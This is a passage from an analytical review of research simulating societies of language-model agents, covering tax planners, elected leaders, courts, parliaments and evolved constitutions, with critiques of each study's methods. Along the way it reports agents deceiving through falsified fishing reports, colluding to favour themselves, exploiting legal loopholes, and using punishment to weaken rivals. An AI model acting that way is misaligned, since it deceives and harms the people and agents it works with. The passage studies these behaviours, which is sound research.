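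The seven-bracket comparison was biased toward the Saez schedule. The researchers couldn't estimate a single elasticity for it, so they tried small changes to the planner's schedule and used the best result as the Saez schedule. This search was very unlikely to produce a schedule worse than the planner's. The result shows that the planner could have achieved somewhat higher welfare, but it is a weak test of the Saez formula.

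In Kleiner's thesis the planner does outperform the Saez formula, but the formula was at a disadvantage because Kleiner used elasticities estimated from American taxpayers, who can avoid tax, and applied the resulting rates to simulated workers, who can't. Diamond and Saez cite one study that found an elasticity of 0.57 for top earners' taxable income but only 0.17 for their income before deductions. With a = 1.5 and g = 0, the formula gives a top tax rate of 54% for the first elasticity and 80% for the second.

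The measure of welfare is also a problem. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's utility by its income before tax and add up the results, which gives more weight to the poor. Kleiner's code counts any income below $1 as $1. A worker with a utility of 40,000 and an income of $50,000 adds 0.8 to the total, whereas one who doesn't work and lives on a $5,000 rebate adds 5,000. A planner could score very well by taxing a few people so heavily that they stop working. Kleiner doesn't report that this happened, but the possibility makes it hard to tell whether a 93% gain in "welfare" means better lives for the workers.

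Other studies have used different measures and found that different policies did best. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies equality by average wealth in an economy of 50 language-model households. Its language-model planner scored higher over the long run than Saez's formula, US federal rates and no tax, but Saez's formula is not designed to maximise that product. In *Economic World Model* (2026), the goal is GDP alone, so a planner has no reason to redistribute unless doing so increases output. A planner that could test tax policies in a simulator before choosing one scored about 6% higher than the same kind of planner without the simulator, and total hours worked also rose.

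### Electing the planner

In the democratic version of *LLM Economist*, the workers vote at the end of each tax year for a planner rather than for a tax rate. Kleiner explains that they elect one of themselves, and that the winner sets the taxes while continuing to work. Voters see their own past hours and utility, and who was planner at the time. In some runs, candidates also publish the tax changes they propose, but the winner can ignore them.

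Some promises would be impossible to keep. Karten and colleagues give an example of a platform that combines an 18% rate for middle incomes with a change to payroll tax credits, but the planner can only adjust bracket rates, and the simulator has no payroll tax.

Karten and colleagues describe two election runs. In the smaller one, with three bounded workers, two kept electing each other and held their utilities at around 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. The paper calls this a "tyranny of the masses". The majority was only two agents, but they did use the tax system at a minority's expense, and no persona in the published examples includes an instruction to form such an alliance.

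In the larger run, 100 workers replaced their planner almost every year. Welfare jumped when a new planner found a good schedule and drifted when a poor planner took over. Karten and colleagues write that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax, but they don't say by how much. They also didn't compare elections with picking a worker at random. That might have produced the same jumps, because each new planner sets a new schedule and some schedules will be good by luck.

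The paper's published algorithm calls an election at fixed intervals and replaces the planner according to the votes. The designers therefore supplied the voting procedure here too, although the paper also describes the political behaviour as arising without hard-coded voting rules. Runs with up to 1,000 workers tested only the software's speed.

### Interests or personas?

In *LLM Economist*, a worker's vote for lower taxes could come from its finances or from the persona in its prompt. The entrepreneur's persona includes the line "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success", while the teacher's includes the belief that the wealthy should pay more.

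For bounded workers, opinion and self-interest can't be separated as explanations for a vote, because a persona's dislike of a tax directly lowers the worker's utility. The isoelastic workers come closer to voting on their finances, particularly in Kleiner's version, where they vote based on their record of hours and utility. But Karten and colleagues put a persona in every worker's prompt and never swapped the personas to test whether the votes would change.

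In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), agents play an environmental policy game with or without personas, and with the payoffs either stated or left for them to infer. A similar tax experiment could give an agent an entrepreneur's persona and a teacher's income to test whether its vote follows the persona or the income.

Studies of attitudes give some evidence on each side. Hashimoto and colleagues gave their households demographic details and personality traits, then put them under a fixed tax and a basic income. Among households with negative views, rich ones used words like "taxpayer" and "Band-Aid", while poor ones complained that support was "insufficient". This looks like self-interest, although the prompt also told each household how its finances compared with everyone else's. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Andy Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested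 whether the work they gave agents affected their politics. They report no big differences in attitudes according to how they treated or paid the agents, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026).

### Paying an institution by choice

*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, describes a simulated society whose members have no opinions about tax. An algorithm called CAB controls the members, with settings that approximate how people play the underlying game. The researchers chose it over language models, which they considered poorly suited to numerical optimisation.

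In each round, a player can keep its tokens, give them to others or use them to attack and steal. Institutions are extra players that follow a script. They announce a fee, defend themselves, punish offences such as non-payment or attacks on members, and hand out what is left. They start with nothing, so they gain power only if members pay them.

The first experiments tested governments that already had power. In a society of 20 members that started out very unequal, a flat tax with redistribution by merit cut the Gini index of inequality, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.59 to about 0.20. Total wealth was 38% higher than without a government, but the richest members ended up worse off.

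Members could then choose between two institutions or neither. The merit institution was designed to reduce inequality, and the proportional one returned money in proportion to the fees each member had paid.

| Choice | Lower class | Middle class | Upper class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 69.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Proportional | 22.1% | 42.2% | 55.7% |
| Neither | 8.1% | 55.9% | 42.9% |

These choices follow from the members' interests, because the researchers tuned each member's behaviour, including which institution it pays, to increase its own wealth. The merit institution had more supporters, but its rival's supporters were richer, and it held 3.8% of society's wealth while the rival held 13.9%.

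Members in this model may support an institution without approving of it. When one of the two institutions attacked non-members without cause, 87% of members joined it because staying outside was dangerous.

### Ballots and exits

Recent simulations seldom let language-model taxpayers vote on a tax rate, except in open-ended towns such as Emergence World, where a tax is one of many possible proposals. A simulated referendum in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) comes close. Its 77 agents, one for each community area of Chicago, voted on 27 transport packages that each included a sales tax rate. Their votes leaned more towards low taxes when they could approve several packages instead of ranking them. They were prompted to consider their disposable income, but they never paid the tax they chose.

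In *Eco3S* (2026), residents have no vote on the tax but can leave. Each year, language-model officials deliberate on the tax rate and spending on canal maintenance. Farmers then choose between joining the state, which offers a stable income in return for taxes, and remaining self-sufficient but exposed to the climate. City dwellers can stay, move to another city or leave the state. Raising the tax too far could therefore cause taxpayers to leave as well as work less.

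## Elected leaders, legislatures and courts made of agents

In *LLM Economist*, a worker who wins an election becomes the planner and can change everyone's tax, because code collects whatever the planner decides. Most simulated officials have much less power. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a town where an unelected legislator writes laws and a court can penalise those who break them. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates a parliament under two crises. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents vote on laws that nobody has to follow. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), fishing communities elect leaders who can propose a quota but can't stop anyone from exceeding it.

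| Study | Who decides | What the decision changes | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A legislator that nobody elects | Laws that a court applies | Penalties and compensation |
| Srinivasan and Patapati | Legislators, with scheduled elections | The list of enacted policies | None described |
| Hota and Jokinen | All agents, voting on one another's drafts | The agents' scores | None |
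| Faulkner and colleagues | Voters, who choose a leader each month | The agenda in everyone's prompt | Criticism in the next discussion |

### A court that can punish

Wang and colleagues put one company and three labourers in an isolated town for four simulated months. Each gets two actions a month. The company is prompted to maximise its capital and starts by paying $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. The labourers try to raise a welfare score based on their wages, cash and hours, and the company's spending on safety. The language model DeepSeek-Chat plays all of them, as well as a legislator and a judge.

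In one setting the town has no laws at first. Labourers can sue, but the judge may only punish what a law already forbids. The legislator periodically reviews the lawsuits and writes laws to fill the gaps. The program adds these laws to the agents' prompts, but agents can still break the laws and risk a penalty. In a version with ready-made laws, a company that pays less than $30 an hour has to make up the shortfall and pay a penalty of 200% of the wages it owes.

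With no legal system, the labourers negotiated, and when that failed they protested, went on strike or damaged company property. The company tried to divide them by offering bonuses to some of them. It did this eight times in six runs, and in seven of those cases fewer than two labourers kept protesting. In the runs where laws could develop, protests and sabotage averaged 5.7 per run, compared with 8 without a legal system, and the labourers filed about seven lawsuits per run. Their welfare averaged 67.5, compared with 58.8 without a legal system. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the results without a legal system (11.8), and each setting had only six runs, so it is suggestive at best.

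The company adapted too. When a new law blocked one way of cutting costs, it switched to another that no law covered, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call "cat-and-mouse". In a version with ready-made laws, it would try a wage of $29.50, 50 cents under the legal minimum, and return to the legal wage after the labourers sued. The company's prompt permits illegal actions if the likely reward outweighs the risk, which explains why it exploited workers. But the prompt has no instruction to go just under the minimum or to retreat after a lawsuit, so those adjustments are fairly good evidence that the prospect of a penalty affected its behaviour.

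In a corrupt version of the town, each ruling or law that favoured the labourers had a 70% chance of turning into one that favoured the company. The labourers' lawsuits fell from 7 per run to 3.7, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. Both sides seem to have learned that the courts favoured the company, but the company's prompt in this version contains an extra passage about corruption, so the company may have been responding to that.

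Wang and colleagues also tested a $200 filing fee combined with a period of lost work. Labourers filed 5.8 lawsuits per run with these penalties and 5.5 without them, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the penalties deterred them from suing. With the penalties, labourers protested less and worked more, but their welfare was still lower, at 69.6 compared with 74.7.

The description of the legal system in labourers' prompts had a much larger effect than the fee. Labourers filed no lawsuits when their prompts portrayed the law as unable to protect the weak, and 9.2 per run when the prompts portrayed it favourably.

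The town's laws have consequences, but its labourers never vote. They can influence the law only by suing and hoping that the legislator responds. American banks were in a similar position when they could lobby for interstate branches but couldn't authorise them.

### A parliament with a charter in its prompts

*Democracy-in-Silico* includes elections. Its 17 agents are ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The simulation runs for ten legislative sessions. In the fourth, the budget falls 40% short. In the ninth, water runs low amid rumours that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

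Srinivasan and Patapati describe eight designs, one for each combination of two electoral systems, two charters and two debate formats. The electoral systems are first-past-the-post and proportional representation. One charter is minimal, with a few weakly enforced rules such as majority voting. The fuller one is named after Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic developed for training a model on written principles. Debate is either free or led by a mediator that looks for common ground and drafts a compromise.

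Their main measure is the Power-Preservation Index, which is meant to show how far agents put their own power ahead of the public good. The results table covers three of the eight designs:

| | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediated debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
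| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Srinivasan and Patapati report figures that look impressive and conclude that institutional design is a powerful way to align a society of agents, but how they got those figures makes the conclusion hard to accept.

The program adds the fuller charter to the prompts of the legislators and the executive. The charter includes instructions to give the opposition access to the agenda, avoid procedural manipulation and put public welfare before the survival of one's faction. The index comes from a rule-based scan of what agents say and write, which picks out phrases in categories such as suppressing the opposition, bypassing the legislature or overreaching in an emergency, and weights them by severity. The charter's instructions are to avoid what the index counts, so the index would fall if agents simply followed their prompts. Because the scan covers words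 and not votes or other actions, it could miss a legislator who politely shut out every opponent, and it would give a bad score to one who made threats and then voted for a compromise.

Some of the rise from two enacted policies to nine is built into the code. Under the minimal charter, the program imitates filibusters by giving a bill some chance of failing even when a majority supports it. Under the fuller charter, the program may veto actions that violate the principles. The mediator's strength is also a numerical setting. The paper doesn't give the failure rate, which would help show how much of the rise comes from the code.

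All three designs in the table use first-past-the-post, so the results can't show whether the electoral system matters. The table also omits mediated debate under the minimal charter, which would help to separate the mediator's effect from the charter's. The published configuration lists a third electoral system, ranked-choice voting, and specifies one run per design, although the table reports averages over several runs. It schedules elections for sessions 5 and 10, and the second comes too late to affect much.

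The debates are vivid, but much of the drama comes from the personas. One legislator, Chen Chen, is given the core belief that power is "the only currency that matters" for bringing about change, and in the budget debate he calls it "the only currency that ever mattered in this town." According to his persona, he may also call for "temporary" authoritarian measures when democratic norms come under threat in a crisis, and in session 4 he moves to invoke emergency powers. Most of this behavior was already written into his persona, though Srinivasan and Patapati present it as psychological decline under stress.

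The mediated debate on the same crisis ended in a compromise that passed by two votes: a temporary surtax on corporate profits, tax credits for companies that create jobs, and a five-year expiry date. This is a more sensible result than blackmail, but the paper doesn't explain how an enacted bill changes citizens' welfare or whether any agent could disobey one. Nobody in this parliament has to decide whether to comply with a law, as the company in *Law in Silico* does.

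### Votes on laws that nobody applies

Hota and Jokinen took inspiration from Suber's game Nomic. Their agents consider four legal puzzles about AI, including a self-driving car collision and the ownership of an AI-composed symphony, for five rounds each. In every round, each agent proposes a law, justifies it and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. The agent whose law wins gets 10 points, and agents get 5 points each if the vote is tied or undecided.

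The researchers compared mixed groups of ten agents, each running on a different open model, with groups of five copies of one model.

| Measure | Mixed groups of ten | Same-model groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for one's own proposal | 3–44%, depending on the model | Up to 87% |
| Votes returned to a supporter from the previous round | 16% | 45% |
| Rounds in which an agent joined or left the winning bloc | 39% | 36% |
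| Later rounds spent in the bloc after joining | 55% | 53% |
| Rounds in which an agent changed its vote | 72% | 43% |

Hota and Jokinen attribute the differences to the mixture of models, which they think discourages self-support and alliances. But the mixed groups were also twice as large. An agent voting at random would choose itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five, and would return a supporter's vote at the same rates. Group size therefore explains some, but not all, of the gap between 16% and 45%.

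Group size fully explains one reported difference. The researchers report that the network of votes was more than twice as dense in same-model groups, at 0.25 compared with 0.11, and interpret this as stronger endorsement within the group. But each agent casts exactly one vote, so *n* agents use *n* of the *n* × (*n* − 1) possible links between them. The density is therefore 1 / (*n* − 1), which is 1/4 for five agents and 1/9 for ten, whatever their opinions of one another.

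The coalition figures are nearly the same in both kinds of group. Their standard deviations are 25 to 33 percentage points, so differences of two or three points mean little. A "bloc" here is the set of agents that voted for the winner, so two agents could belong to it because they liked the same draft, without any agreement between them.

The scoring may also have encouraged self-voting. If five agents all vote for themselves, they get 5 points each, or 25 in total, whereas a clear winner gets 10 points and the others get nothing. Copies of Llama2 voted for themselves 87% of the time, which is a good way for the group to collect points.

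Some models were much better at winning votes than others. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 mixed rounds, while Llama3 and Gemma3 won one each, and 30 rounds had no winner. It is unclear what the successful proposals had in common, because the researchers didn't test whether competing laws differed in substance or only in wording.

In NomicLaw, a winning law is never applied. No simulated car manufacturer has to pay damages, and no court has to interpret the text. The law also doesn't change the rules of the simulation, as a successful proposal would in Suber's game. If agents passed a law abolishing voting, the program would still ask them to vote in the next round. The experiment can show which arguments appeal to which models, but it gives agents no reason to consider how a bad law would affect them.

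### Leaders who can only persuade

The agents in the study by Faulkner and colleagues are affected by the results. Eight of them fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and each earns $1,000 per ton caught. After the monthly catch, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit. A run lasts six months unless the stock collapses first. At the average factor of 2, each agent can sustainably catch 6.25 tons a month from a full lake.

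Four of the agents are candidates and four are voters. The candidates' personas range from altruistic (willing to give up income for others) through prosocial and individualistic to competitive (wanting others to do worse). Each month the candidates publish agendas, and the voters elect a leader by plurality. All eight agents then decide privately how much to catch. Everyone's prompt includes the leader's agenda. The leader also sees the true catches first, writes the official report on them and opens the discussion. In half of the runs, the prompts allow agents to deceive one another, so a leader can falsify the report.

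Averaged over all settings, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and caught 55.4% more fish. They also survived 35.5% longer than groups with a fixed leader. The averages hide large differences between settings, shown here in months of survival:

| Model and setting | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest | 4.47 | 5.80 | 1.90 |
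| GPT-4.1, honest | 5.40 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4.1, deception allowed | 3.33 | 5.00 | 3.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 5.73 | 6.00 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4.1, honest, 20 agents | 5.60 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

A fixed prosocial leader outlasted the elected leaders in all eight settings tested. Elected leaders did better than the average fixed leader, largely because that average includes competitive leaders, whose lakes usually collapsed in the first month. Elections helped by making such leaders rare. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none.

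This choice was easy for voters because the selfish candidates stated their aims openly. A sample agenda from an honest individualist includes a plan to set the other fishermen against one another. A competitive candidate that was allowed to deceive still listed "Maximize Personal Gain" as its first principle. A harder test would include candidates who campaign as altruists and then overfish.

The comparison with leaderless groups is less informative than it looks, because those groups have no agenda and contain only neutral voters, with no altruists who hold back. An elected group has a plan before anyone fishes, while a leaderless group first talks after the first catch. This matters most with 20 agents, who can sustainably take only 2.5 tons each. Without a leader, they emptied the lake in the first month of every run, before a discussion could help. The prompt for writing an agenda also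 requires principles for sustainable fishing and a way to allocate quotas. A notice from the researchers with a sensible quota might have worked just as well.

When prompts called for honesty, leaderless groups of Gemini agents survived for nearly the full six months. But they fished too cautiously, catching 114 tons in total compared with 213 for groups with elected leaders. In this case, a shared plan seems to have helped agents fish more.

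The agenda prompt also requires an "enforcement approach", and candidates proposed fines, suspensions and spot checks. The simulation cannot carry these out, just as the planners in *LLM Economist* couldn't deliver the payroll tax changes they promised. In groups of GPT-4o agents with one candidate of each type and honest prompts, competitive agents caught an average of 11.5 tons a month, almost twice the sustainable share.

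Two conversations show how little a leader can do about this. In one, the elected leader Julia, an altruist, proposes a quota of 4.1 tons. Jack, an individualist who caught 20 tons the month before, asks for 6, and others back him until Julia settles on 5.5. In another, the leader Kate asks Jack why he took 10 tons. He replies that he will keep aiming for his own best outcome "as long as the rules are loose", and asks how the group will monitor and enforce its quotas. Faulkner and colleagues leave enforcement to future work.

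### What an election can do without binding power

Agents who broadly want the same thing can benefit from electing a leader even if the leader's plan is not binding. The election gives them a shared number to aim for, and it can keep an openly selfish candidate's plan out of everyone's prompt. Both benefits depend on the text the winner shows the others. A good unelected leader does at least as well in the fishery, so there is no sign that agents follow an agenda more closely because they voted for it.

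An election like this does little to restrain an agent that wants more than its share. Jack lost the vote, heard the criticism and said that he would carry on. The company in *Law in Silico* had an equally selfish goal, but it restored the legal wage after a lawsuit. The two worlds are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that the threat of a penalty, which came from an unelected legislator, changed behaviour where an election result did not.

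None of the four studies separates the effect of electing a leader from the effect of giving that leader power. Researchers could do this in the fishery simulation by comparing four kinds of group with the same personas. Leaders would be either elected or appointed, and their quotas would be either advisory or enforced by the simulator. If agents followed the same advisory quota more often when it came from an elected leader than from an appointed one, the election itself would have given the quota some authority.

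## Constitutions agents debate compared with constitutions found by search

In a fishing simulation, an agent named Julia could not hold another agent, Jack, to her quota because she had no way to penalise him. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents write their own rules and gave them a way to penalise one another with little loss to themselves. None of the groups wrote a rule that used these penalties, but an automated search for good constitutions found one that did. The researchers conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members.

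### Three worlds and one score

Each run has two teams of three agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every ten turns, the simulator's "overseer" removes the worst-performing agent.

- In the gridworld, agents gather wood, stone and gems for building projects over 80 turns. They can also attack and steal.
- In the public goods game, each player gets 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds. The simulator multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it among the surviving players. A player can also spend up to 3 tokens on punishment, and each one removes 3 tokens from the target.
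- In the trading game, agents swap goods for 40 turns, each with a private stock and a private goal.

The control groups have no constitution. The deliberating groups start with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent can propose two amendments, which pass by simple majority. Despite their name, these groups vote without discussion, because the researchers switched off the debate stage. The remaining groups receive a finished constitution from the search on the first turn and cannot change it.

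The researchers grade every run with a stability score:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

*P* is productivity, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is conflict. All three run from 0 to 1, and a negative score counts as 0. The score comes from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026). They give total output the most weight and include survival out of concern for the worst off.

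The survival term doesn't affect how groups compare within each game, because the overseer removes agents on a fixed schedule. Two of the six agents always survive the 40-turn games, so a group can score at most 0.6. In the gridworld, the overseer has removed every agent by turn 60, so the maximum is 0.5.

### How the search works

Kumar and colleagues also devised the search, which treats a constitution as a short list of rules with priorities. A language model receives the current list, its score, and a prompt to check whether the rules are specific enough and whether agents are wasting turns. The model returns a revised list, and the program scores it by running the simulation under the new rules.

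Three populations of ten constitutions evolve separately for 30 rounds of revision, except that every five rounds the best fifth of each population moves to the next population. This migration helps the search escape dead ends. One search with a single population got stuck at a score of 0.255, and 65% of its agents' actions were messages and other social moves. A search with three populations reached 0.577.

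That search started from a constitution that scored 0 and instructed agents to attack, hoard and look after themselves. It ended with seven rules that averaged 0.556 over ten runs. The first rule, "Deposit First", requires agents to hand over any resource the team needs before doing anything else. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and three principles about being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249.

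The comparison with deliberation uses the same seven rules as its evolved gridworld constitution. Niranjani and colleagues write that both methods started from scratch, but the search in the earlier paper reached these rules from the hostile starting point, so the gridworld comparison may not have been quite fair.

### The main results

The researchers ran each condition ten times in each world. These are the average scores:

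| | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved constitution clearly beat deliberation in the first two worlds, by 0.139 and 0.096. Deliberation beat having no constitution in the public goods game, but its lead in the gridworld could be due to chance.

No constitution made a reliable difference in trading. Niranjani and colleagues argue that no general rule can identify a good bargain when its value depends on what the other trader privately wants. That is plausible, but the scoring is also odd because it counts refused offers as conflict. One evolved rule tells traders to refuse only when they can't supply the goods.

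Timing accounts for roughly a third of the gap in public goods. The deliberating groups played the first quarter of the game before they could pass any rules, so even if they had switched to full contribution at their first vote, they would have scored only about 0.44.

### When contributing destroys value

The researchers then changed the multiplier in another 90 public goods runs. At 0.75, ten tokens in the pot become 7.5, so the group is richest if nobody contributes. The evolved constitution still had a rule that everyone contribute 10 tokens, and it fell from first place to last. The table shows the average score and, in brackets, each player's average final wealth, calculated from the reported productivity.

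| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284 tokens) | 0.380 (338) | 0.470 (444) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (261) | 0.465 (292) | 0.475 (300) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (251) | 0.536 (263) | 0.477 (226) |

The wealth figures matter because the score measures productivity relative to a maximum that depends on the multiplier. *P* is average wealth divided by what a player would earn over 40 rounds if everyone contributed everything. Players whom the overseer removes stop earning, so universal full contribution gives a *P* of 0.75 and a score of 0.475 whatever the multiplier. The evolved constitution's score therefore stayed level while its players' wealth halved, and the control groups' score rose by more than half although they grew poorer. The reversal is real, since ranking by wealth in tokens gives the same order.

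### The arithmetic of punishment

At the original multiplier, a player who withholds 10 tokens forgoes its own return of 10 × 1.5 / 6 = 2.5 tokens, for a net gain of 7.5. Two punishment tokens take away 6, leaving a gain of 1.5, but three take away 9, so the player loses by withholding.

The evolved constitution requires anyone who sees a player contribute less than 10 to punish that player with one token in the next round. Each player may spend no more than one token a round, so at least three of the other five must act. If all five do, the free rider loses 15 tokens and the punishers spend 5 in total.

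The overseer makes this harder because it removes the poorest player. One free rider among five full contributors earns 22.5 tokens in a round, while they earn 12.5 each. After three punishments, the free rider still has 13.5, more than anyone else. A fourth brings it down to 10.5, below the four punishers, who have 11.5 each. The contributor who didn't punish still has 12.5, the most of anyone. An agent trying to avoid removal therefore has a selfish reason to oppose a duty to punish.

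Niranjani and colleagues credit punishment with much of the evolved constitution's success. Productivity under that constitution averaged 0.744, almost exactly the figure for universal full contribution, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The threat of punishment may have made players contribute, or they may have been following the first rule, "always contribute 10 tokens each round". The study did not include a run without the punishment rule, which would have separated the two explanations.

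Punishment at this price may not work on language models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave six sizes of the older model Qwen 2.5 the option to punish at the same price. With punishment available, final contributions fell slightly at every size, whereas in human experiments they rise by about 12 tokens out of 20. Some sizes mostly punished the players who gave the most.

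*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of turns without a manager, and in 100% once a manager could punish at the same price. But the managed groups could also talk. In a separate test, conversation without a manager raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%, so most of the improvement may not come from punishment.

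### Agents that punished without a rule

The appendix to *Internal vs. External* lists conflict as zero in every public goods run. It defines conflict there as the share of all tokens that players spend on punishment. A zero would therefore mean that nobody punished anyone, but the reported scores contradict this.

The clearest case is a multiplier of 1, where the pot returns exactly what players put in, so contributions cannot change the group's total wealth. Before punishment, the players receive 1,800 tokens in all, counting only the rounds in which each is alive. The control groups finished with about 1,570. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the missing 230 imply about 58 punishment tokens per run. The scores give the same estimate. They fall short of 0.5P + 0.1 by 0.0048, which implies a *C* of 0.024, and 0.024 of the full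 budget of 2,400 tokens is about 58.

The same method gives estimates for the other multipliers:

| | Share of tokens contributed | Punishment tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1.5, no constitution | 14% | 55 |
| Multiplier 1.5, deliberated | 34% | 20 |
| Multiplier 0.75, no constitution | 1% | 72 |
| Multiplier 0.75, deliberated | 35% | 16 |

The control groups punished most when almost nobody was contributing, so they can't have been enforcing a norm of contribution. More likely they were using punishment to weaken rivals, since spending one token removes three from a rival who might otherwise outlive the attacker. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) likewise found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage, even without instructions to do so.

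These estimates also cast doubt on Niranjani and colleagues' argument that the agents' rules tracked the incentives. They base it on the deliberating groups beating the control groups at every multiplier, but the deliberating groups contributed about a third of their tokens both when contributing created wealth and when it destroyed it. At a multiplier of 0.75, they did better than the control groups because they punished each other less.

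### Why no group proposed it

In 30 deliberation runs, ten in each world, no group adopted a rule telling agents to pay to punish others, and the researchers report that no agent proposed one. They say the cause is structural, in that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members, while this reluctance doesn't constrain an outside optimiser.

The agents' own laws are hard to reconcile with a reluctance to sanction members. In 29 of the 30 runs, they adopted some kind of official penalty, such as a 10% cut in resources for agents who contributed too little. One trading group adopted elimination for repeated failure.

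Counting all 30 runs also overstates how often agents could have proposed the rule that the search found. Only ten runs took place in the game where they could have done so. The trading game has no punishment action, and the closest action in the gridworld is a physical attack.

Differences in the prompts may explain much of the rest. In the public goods game, the search model's prompt includes a worked example of free riding, the price and effect of punishment, and the scoring formula. The prompt for proposing amendments has none of these, only the current constitution, a performance summary, the agent's total contributions, and general questions about gaps in the rules and why agents are being eliminated. An agent with that prompt could easily arrive at a minimum contribution, which groups adopted in 27 of the 30 runs. The agents had read about punishment in their instructions for playing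 the game, but a reminder in the amendment prompt might have changed what they proposed.

Training towards agreeable language is a weaker explanation. GPT-OSS spent dozens of tokens per run on hurting other players, so it did not generally avoid punishing others. Training could still affect how it writes laws. The deliberated constitutions contain mentorship schemes, warnings and "performance improvement plans", which read like a company handbook. A model trained on many such documents may write laws as if management will carry out the penalties.

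Another model might have written different laws. Seyedin and colleagues found that Grok managed groups through punishment alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied more on talk and deals, and GPT-4o seldom used its powers. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents vote on norms for a fishery where they can already punish one another. When the researchers kept the vote but stopped agents from learning from successful peers, GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds and the other models' groups lasted about 32.

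Some evidence supports a narrower form of reluctance. Agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* write laws that remove members, then vote those laws down. People can also be readier to punish than to vote for punishment. Rutström (2019) found that participants often used sanctions when they had them, yet a clear majority voted for an institution without them.

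But people's reluctance to allow punishment can fade. *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009) studied 160 group votes on whom members could punish. Groups were unwilling to allow any punishment at first, but gradually moved towards allowing it for low contributors. The agents in the public goods game had only four rounds of voting, the last on the final turn.

Groups of language models can also vote for sanctions when they are given a procedure for doing so. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a majority vote in a fishing simulation returns an offender's catch to the common stock. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. However, the offender was a greedy outsider, so the experiment provides little evidence about sanctions on members. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise gives agents a ready-made choice between a group with sanctions and one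 without.

The agents were willing to penalise low contributors, but they wrote laws that relied on an administration that did not exist, and the prompt did not direct them to the tool they had. This explanation fits the evidence and is simpler than supposing they were reluctant to punish.

### What separates a 5% penalty from punishment

The rules that deliberating agents proposed included a 5% penalty for contributing less than a set minimum. The penalty would make a player who gives too little poorer, but Niranjani and colleagues don't count it as punishment, which they define as an agent giving up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. That definition matches the economics literature, but whether anyone can carry out the rule matters more.

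Both the penalty and the evolved punishment rule are text rules. The evolved rule names an action available in the simulator and specifies when each player should take it. The penalty requires an official to find the offender and take the money, but the simulation has no such official. The best-scoring public goods group wrote a text rule as though it were executable, stating that the system would "automatically" correct contributions outside the permitted range. The researchers acknowledge that agents only read such rules and decided whether to comply.

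The penalty may also be too small to deter free riding. A free rider earns at most 22.5 tokens in a round, and 5% of that is about 1 token, far less than the 7.5 it gains by withholding everything. If the penalty applied to accumulated wealth, it would outweigh the gain only for a player with more than 150 tokens.

If the penalty had been larger and collected by code, the agents' approach could have worked better than the evolved rule. Players would not have had to pay to punish, so they could not have left punishment to others, and they could not have penalized a rival who had obeyed. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that contracts and mediation, two binding mechanisms of this kind, did most for cooperation among capable models. The contracts automatically transfer payments between players, and the mediator acts for players who delegate their choice to it.

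Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining their two methods by starting from an evolved constitution and letting agents amend it when conditions change. At a multiplier of 0.75, the agents would have to notice that contributing was making them poorer and repeal the rule that required it. The deliberating groups had no such rule at the same multiplier, and they still contributed about a third of their tokens.

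## Laws written as code in a shared fishery

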